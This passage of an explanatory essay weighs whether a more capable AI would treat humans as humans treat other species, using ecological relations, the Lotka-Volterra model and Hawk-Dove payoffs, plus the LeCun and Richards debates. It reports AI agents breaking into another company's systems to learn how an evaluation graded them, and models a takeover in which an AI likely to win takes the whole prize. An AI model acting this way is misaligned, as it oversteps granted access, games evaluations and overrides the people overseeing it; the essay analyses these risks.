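With a gap of 718 rating points, the best human chess player in history would have an expected score of about 1.6 percent, close to Vinding's own figure, and would lose almost every game. A difference of degree can be enough for complete dominance, at least in chess.

Speed alone could have a similar effect. Another commenter imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by events after a few waking days. AI also has advantages in accumulating culture. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, but copying a trained AI takes seconds or minutes. One system can be an expert in every field at once, so a result in one field need not go unnoticed in another for years. And since an AI can leave exact copies of itself, it need not lose skills as the Polar Inuit did when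 their elders died.

An AI also learns from the written record that humans have built up. A commenter doubts that anyone could have trained a useful language model in 1950, even with today's computers, because there was no internet to train it on. Much of the ability of today's AI comes from human culture, but it learned in a few months of training what humans took thousands of years to write down.

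In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that physicists do not run the world, much as LeCun says that the smartest people do not rule. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, and does not expect a single AI to outthink them. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could cooperate in pursuit of their own goals. Both Patel and the reader expect the power to come from large numbers of AIs working together.

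A recent case gives some idea of how well AIs can do this. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents, with some direction from a researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which statements still needed proof.

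*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt by 1,000 agents, using ordinary software tools and with no researchers steering them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first attempt, with a proof one-seventh as long. They also started with 47 lemmas proved in the first attempt, much as a new generation starts from what the last one knew. The effect of this inheritance is hard to judge because the second team was also larger and ran on a newer model.

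The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had £1 million in funding over five years for a related project, checked the September proof and found it correct. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, he writes that the proof faithfully follows the early human literature and adds no new mathematics. He was impressed that a swarm of AIs could formalize thousands of pages of that literature in 11 days.

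So far this fits the view that AI mainly adds speed. The agents shared what they learned by writing it down, as people do, and they worked on a problem that humans had already solved. The task was also unusually favorable, since it divides into small pieces that a computer can check. But no human institution can produce 1,000 equally trained mathematicians on demand and have them finish in little more than a day. Humans can also use the result, which chimpanzees could never do with human mathematics. People will mostly have to use it without reading it, though, because the September proof is 13 million lines long.

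## Would a more capable AI treat humans as humans treat other species?

Humans treat other species in very different ways. They shoot wolves, breed chickens, plant flowers for bees and ignore most plankton. So even if AI came to stand above humans as humans stand above other animals, we would still need to know which animals to compare ourselves with. Ecologists sort relations between species by who gains and who loses. The main candidates are:

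| Relation | Stronger side | Weaker side | Example | Counterpart with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predation | Gains, and needs the weaker side | Loses | Lynx and hares | None, since AI does not eat people |
| Competition | Loses a little | Loses a lot | Ranchers and grizzly bears in California | AI and people want the same land or electricity |
| Habitat loss | Barely notices | Loses | Loggers and forest animals | AI covers farmland with machines |
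| Domestication | Gains | Gets food and shelter but little freedom | Farmers and chickens | AI keeps people because they are useful |
| Mutualism | Gains | Gains | Beekeepers and honeybees | AI and people each supply what the other lacks |

Predation fits worst, because a predator's numbers depend on its prey. In the simplest mathematical model, named after Lotka and Volterra, predators multiply in proportion to the prey available and otherwise die off at a steady rate:

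change in predators = (b × prey − m) × predators

Here b measures how well predators turn prey into offspring, and m is the share of predators that die in each period. If the prey disappear, predators keep dying and no new ones are born. With m at 0.3 a year, 100 predators become 70 after one year and 49 after two. Canada lynx come close to this pattern, since their numbers crash soon after those of the snowshoe hares they eat. An AI that harmed people would not be limited in this way, because it does not need people for food.

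Most of the outcomes people fear look more like habitat loss or domestication. Bostrom's superintelligence that turns the planet into a computer is an extreme case of habitat loss. In *Domination*, the lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick fears an entity that might turn humans into "domesticated animals grazing in its pasture", though he does not fear the people of superior intelligence he often meets. Such an AI might not even be very clever. It would need the power grid maintained, and the simplest solution would be to use people, who are plentiful and easy to manipulate online. It would also give them things they like, since authoritarian rulers have found that this reduces resistance.

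Butterick offers this as a thought experiment, and there is little evidence that such an AI would emerge on its own from something like an advertising network. The scenario is still useful because the AI in it both depends on humans and controls them.

### AI's dependence on people

The best-developed case against the comparison with other species starts from this dependence. In 2023 four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. Part of their objection is that species depend on one another in a web with no "top" or "bottom", and that biologists who speak of dominance usually mean relations within a single species. The smarter species also doesn't always survive. The Late Devonian extinction, which plants probably helped cause by changing the atmosphere, wiped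 out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

The claim that there is no top is right about power in general, which has no agreed scale, but too strong for food webs, where ecologists measure trophic levels and call some animals apex predators. The Devonian example supports both sides, because it also shows a new form of life destroying much of what was there before without hunting it or intending to harm it.

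Richards and colleagues then list three ways in which one species drives another to extinction, and argue that none of them applied to AI as it stood:

- **Competition for resources.** People supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so AI is not competing with them.
- **Hunting and over-consumption.** AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill many of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but people would first have to build such weapons and hand them over.
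- **Changes to the climate or habitat.** AI's carbon emissions were small compared with those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centers to build.

They conclude that a superintelligence would see that it needs humans, much as humans need the plants that produce their oxygen, and would try to preserve them, making mutualism far more likely than competition. They accept that this could change if machines took over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data center construction, cable-laying and all the logistics connecting them. But they expect that to take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

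Critics reply that the argument applies only to a stage in AI's development that will end. Horses and farmers had a mutualism of sorts for thousands of years, but the number of working horses collapsed once tractors could do the job. An AI that plans ahead could cooperate with people only while it needs them. Both sides agree that AI depends on people now, but they disagree mainly about how long this will last and whether people would use their chances to intervene.

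There is some reason to doubt that a more capable AI would treat humans as humans treat other species. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One country tries to grant its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may take over the first. Governments that expect this have a reason to automate their supply chains even if they would all prefer to wait.

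Driverless taxis show roughly how fast physical automation is moving. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. So machines can do a difficult physical job better than people. But Waymo worked for more than a decade before opening the service to the public, and it started in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and the weather is good. Automating a mine or a chip factory is a different problem. Chip factories already use robots to carry silicon wafers between machines, but people still build the factories, install the machines and repair them.

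AI's need for human thinking is therefore falling much faster than its need for human physical labor. A superintelligence might speed up robotics too, which would make past progress a poor guide. It might also get people to do the physical work for it. Richards and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognize such manipulation, as companies now train staff to spot phishing emails. That seems a weak defense against something much better at persuasion than any human scammer, and it would not help if the AI paid people good wages instead of manipulating them.

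Data centers compete with their neighbors for land and electricity, and many also compete for water, which they use for cooling. The claim that AI does not compete with people for resources therefore needs qualifying. For now the competitors are companies, which people can regulate. If an AI controlled those companies, people would have less power to stop the competition.

Even a lasting dependence on humans would not guarantee that an AI treated them well. Humans cannot live without plants, yet they clear forests and grow wheat in rows. They protect the supply of oxygen and food, and they decide which plants grow where. Some biologists count domestication as a form of mutualism because chickens vastly outnumber their wild ancestors, but by that standard Butterick's pasture would also be mutualism.

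### Would AI want to be on top?

Yann LeCun has a different reason for thinking that humans will keep their position. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, fully expects AI to become more intelligent than humans in every domain. He still thinks humans will remain the "apex species", by which he means the species that sets the agenda. He argues that intelligence is separate from the urge to dominate, which evolution gave to social animals that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans are very clever but mostly solitary, and LeCun says they lack that urge.

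LeCun had made much the same point in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank. They argued that AI has no such history and that its designers can choose its drives. LeCun compares future AI to a brilliant member of a politician's staff who has no wish to take the politician's job. He repeats the idea in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation about science with James Manyika of Google, saying that even if AI systems become better at research than scientists, "we will still be their boss". He expects scientists to direct AI as professors direct doctoral students, but adds that the students, unlike the AI, are meant to become independent.

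LeCun is right that an AI need not inherit a primate's desire to dominate. This is a good answer to Altman, who assumed that both species would want to be dominant, but a much weaker one to Bostrom and Russell, whose arguments don't rely on that desire. Two agents come into conflict whenever their goals cannot both be met, and the more capable one tends to win. The ranchers who killed California's grizzlies wanted to protect their cattle and didn't need any desire to dominate bears.

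Animals also often dominate others as a means to an end, such as food or mates, as a comment on LeCun's claim notes in the LessWrong discussion *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*. Male orangutans, for example, live mostly alone but fight each other over females.

AI agents have already come into conflict with people in this way. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Agents trying to get a good grade would have reason to do this even if they had no aim of ruling people.

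AI can also acquire a drive to dominate from its owners. Scientific American's opinion piece predicts that AI will spread through hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machines that do the research and operations. The owner of such a company could use the AI's abilities to pursue their own ambitions. The owner would still be in charge of the AI, as LeCun's politician is in charge of the staff, but other people could be at risk from both.

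### What currently limits the danger

Much of LeCun's case therefore depends on whether people can design AI that reliably does what they want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

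If that judgment is right, it weakens LeCun's argument, because he expects AI to stay subservient after it becomes more intelligent than humans, when the limit on its capability would no longer exist.

AI capabilities are already growing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the separate danger that AI will speed up its own development. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

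Skorburg thinks the unreliability of AI agents protects people for now. The agents can do remarkable things but not dependably, which makes a long, secret plan hard to carry out. He does not expect this gap between capability and reliability to last. He worries less about a rebellion than about people closing the gap, as they probably will, by rebuilding their own work around what AI can do. In ecological terms, they would be altering their own habitat to suit another species.

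### Living beside something stronger

Some writers expect coexistence even with an AI whose goals differ from ours, because most pairs of species coexist. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among them. The wolves could easily take young geladas but catch rodents instead, and they may keep other predators away. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees but need them to pollinate crops. Other species survive because conflict is not worth the trouble. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, but nobody tries to exterminate them. Humans ignore most sea creatures.

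Greater capability need not change this pattern, according to this argument. A more capable AI could destroy humans more easily, but it could also avoid them more easily or find more ways to trade with them. Humans and AI can already talk to each other. Katja Grace, who helped write AI Impacts' version of the second species argument, has pointed out that humans would have plenty of work to offer ants if they could talk to them.

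This is a good reason not to treat extermination as the default. But counting species this way assumes that humans are equally likely to resemble any of them. The species people ignore mostly live where people don't want to be or are too small to get in the way. Large animals on useful land have done much worse, and so have the ocean's biggest fish and whales. Humans are large animals who occupy the best farmland and run the power stations. Even a very capable AI that wanted those things could avoid conflict only by giving them up. Trade has a similar limit, since it protects people only while they can offer something the AI cannot get more easily without them.

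Scientific American's piece offers some hope based on the history of niches, the different ways organisms make a living. When animals and plants evolved, bacteria did not disappear. Many carried on as before, and others moved into the animals' guts. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so perhaps they could mine the outer planets and leave Earth to us. But the piece also notes that many of the first large animals, more than 500 million years ago, died out without descendants. The survival of bacteria makes it plausible that some older forms of life will find a place beside a new one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether humans will.

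### When fighting does not pay

Animals often avoid fights because even the winner of a contest risks injury. The Hawk-Dove game, which helps explain why the smarter animal may not win, also shows how much this restraint depends on the cost. Suppose the prize is worth V = 4 and losing a fight costs C = 10. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share the prize and get 2 each. If a share p of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

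hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

dove: 0 × p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The two are equal when p = 0.4. When hawks are rarer than that, they do better than doves and spread, but when they are more common, they injure each other so often that doves do better. The population therefore settles at 40 percent hawks, and most encounters end without a fight.

Suppose the harm from losing a fight falls to C = 2. Two hawks that meet can then expect (4 − 2)/2 = 1 each, so a hawk's average payoff becomes 4 − 3p, while a dove's is still 2 − 2p. Hawks do better at every value of p, so once losing does little enough harm, they take over completely and restraint disappears. Each individual then averages 1, although each would have averaged 2 in a population of doves.

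All of this assumes that the contestants are equally strong. Suppose instead that an AI has a probability w of winning a fight with humans, and keep V = 4 and C = 10. If humans resist, the AI can expect:

4w − 10(1 − w) = 14w − 10

The AI's expected payoff from a fight is above zero, the payoff for giving way, whenever its chance of winning, w, is greater than about 0.71. If humans give way, the AI gets 4 by being a hawk and only 2 by sharing. So above that threshold, the AI does best as a hawk whatever humans do. When w is 0.99, the AI can expect 3.86 from a fight and humans can expect −9.86, so humans do better to give way and get nothing. The result looks peaceful because no fight takes place, but the AI gets the whole prize.

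The game leaves out trade and treats the prize as fixed, although humans and AI might produce much more together than either could alone. It also assumes that the AI cares only about the prize, but an AI that valued human welfare might share it whatever its odds of winning. Even an AI that would probably win may choose not to fight if losing would do it enough harm. If C were 1,000, the AI would need a better than 99.6 percent chance of winning for fighting to be the better choice. People who could still cut off its electricity might be able to do that much harm.
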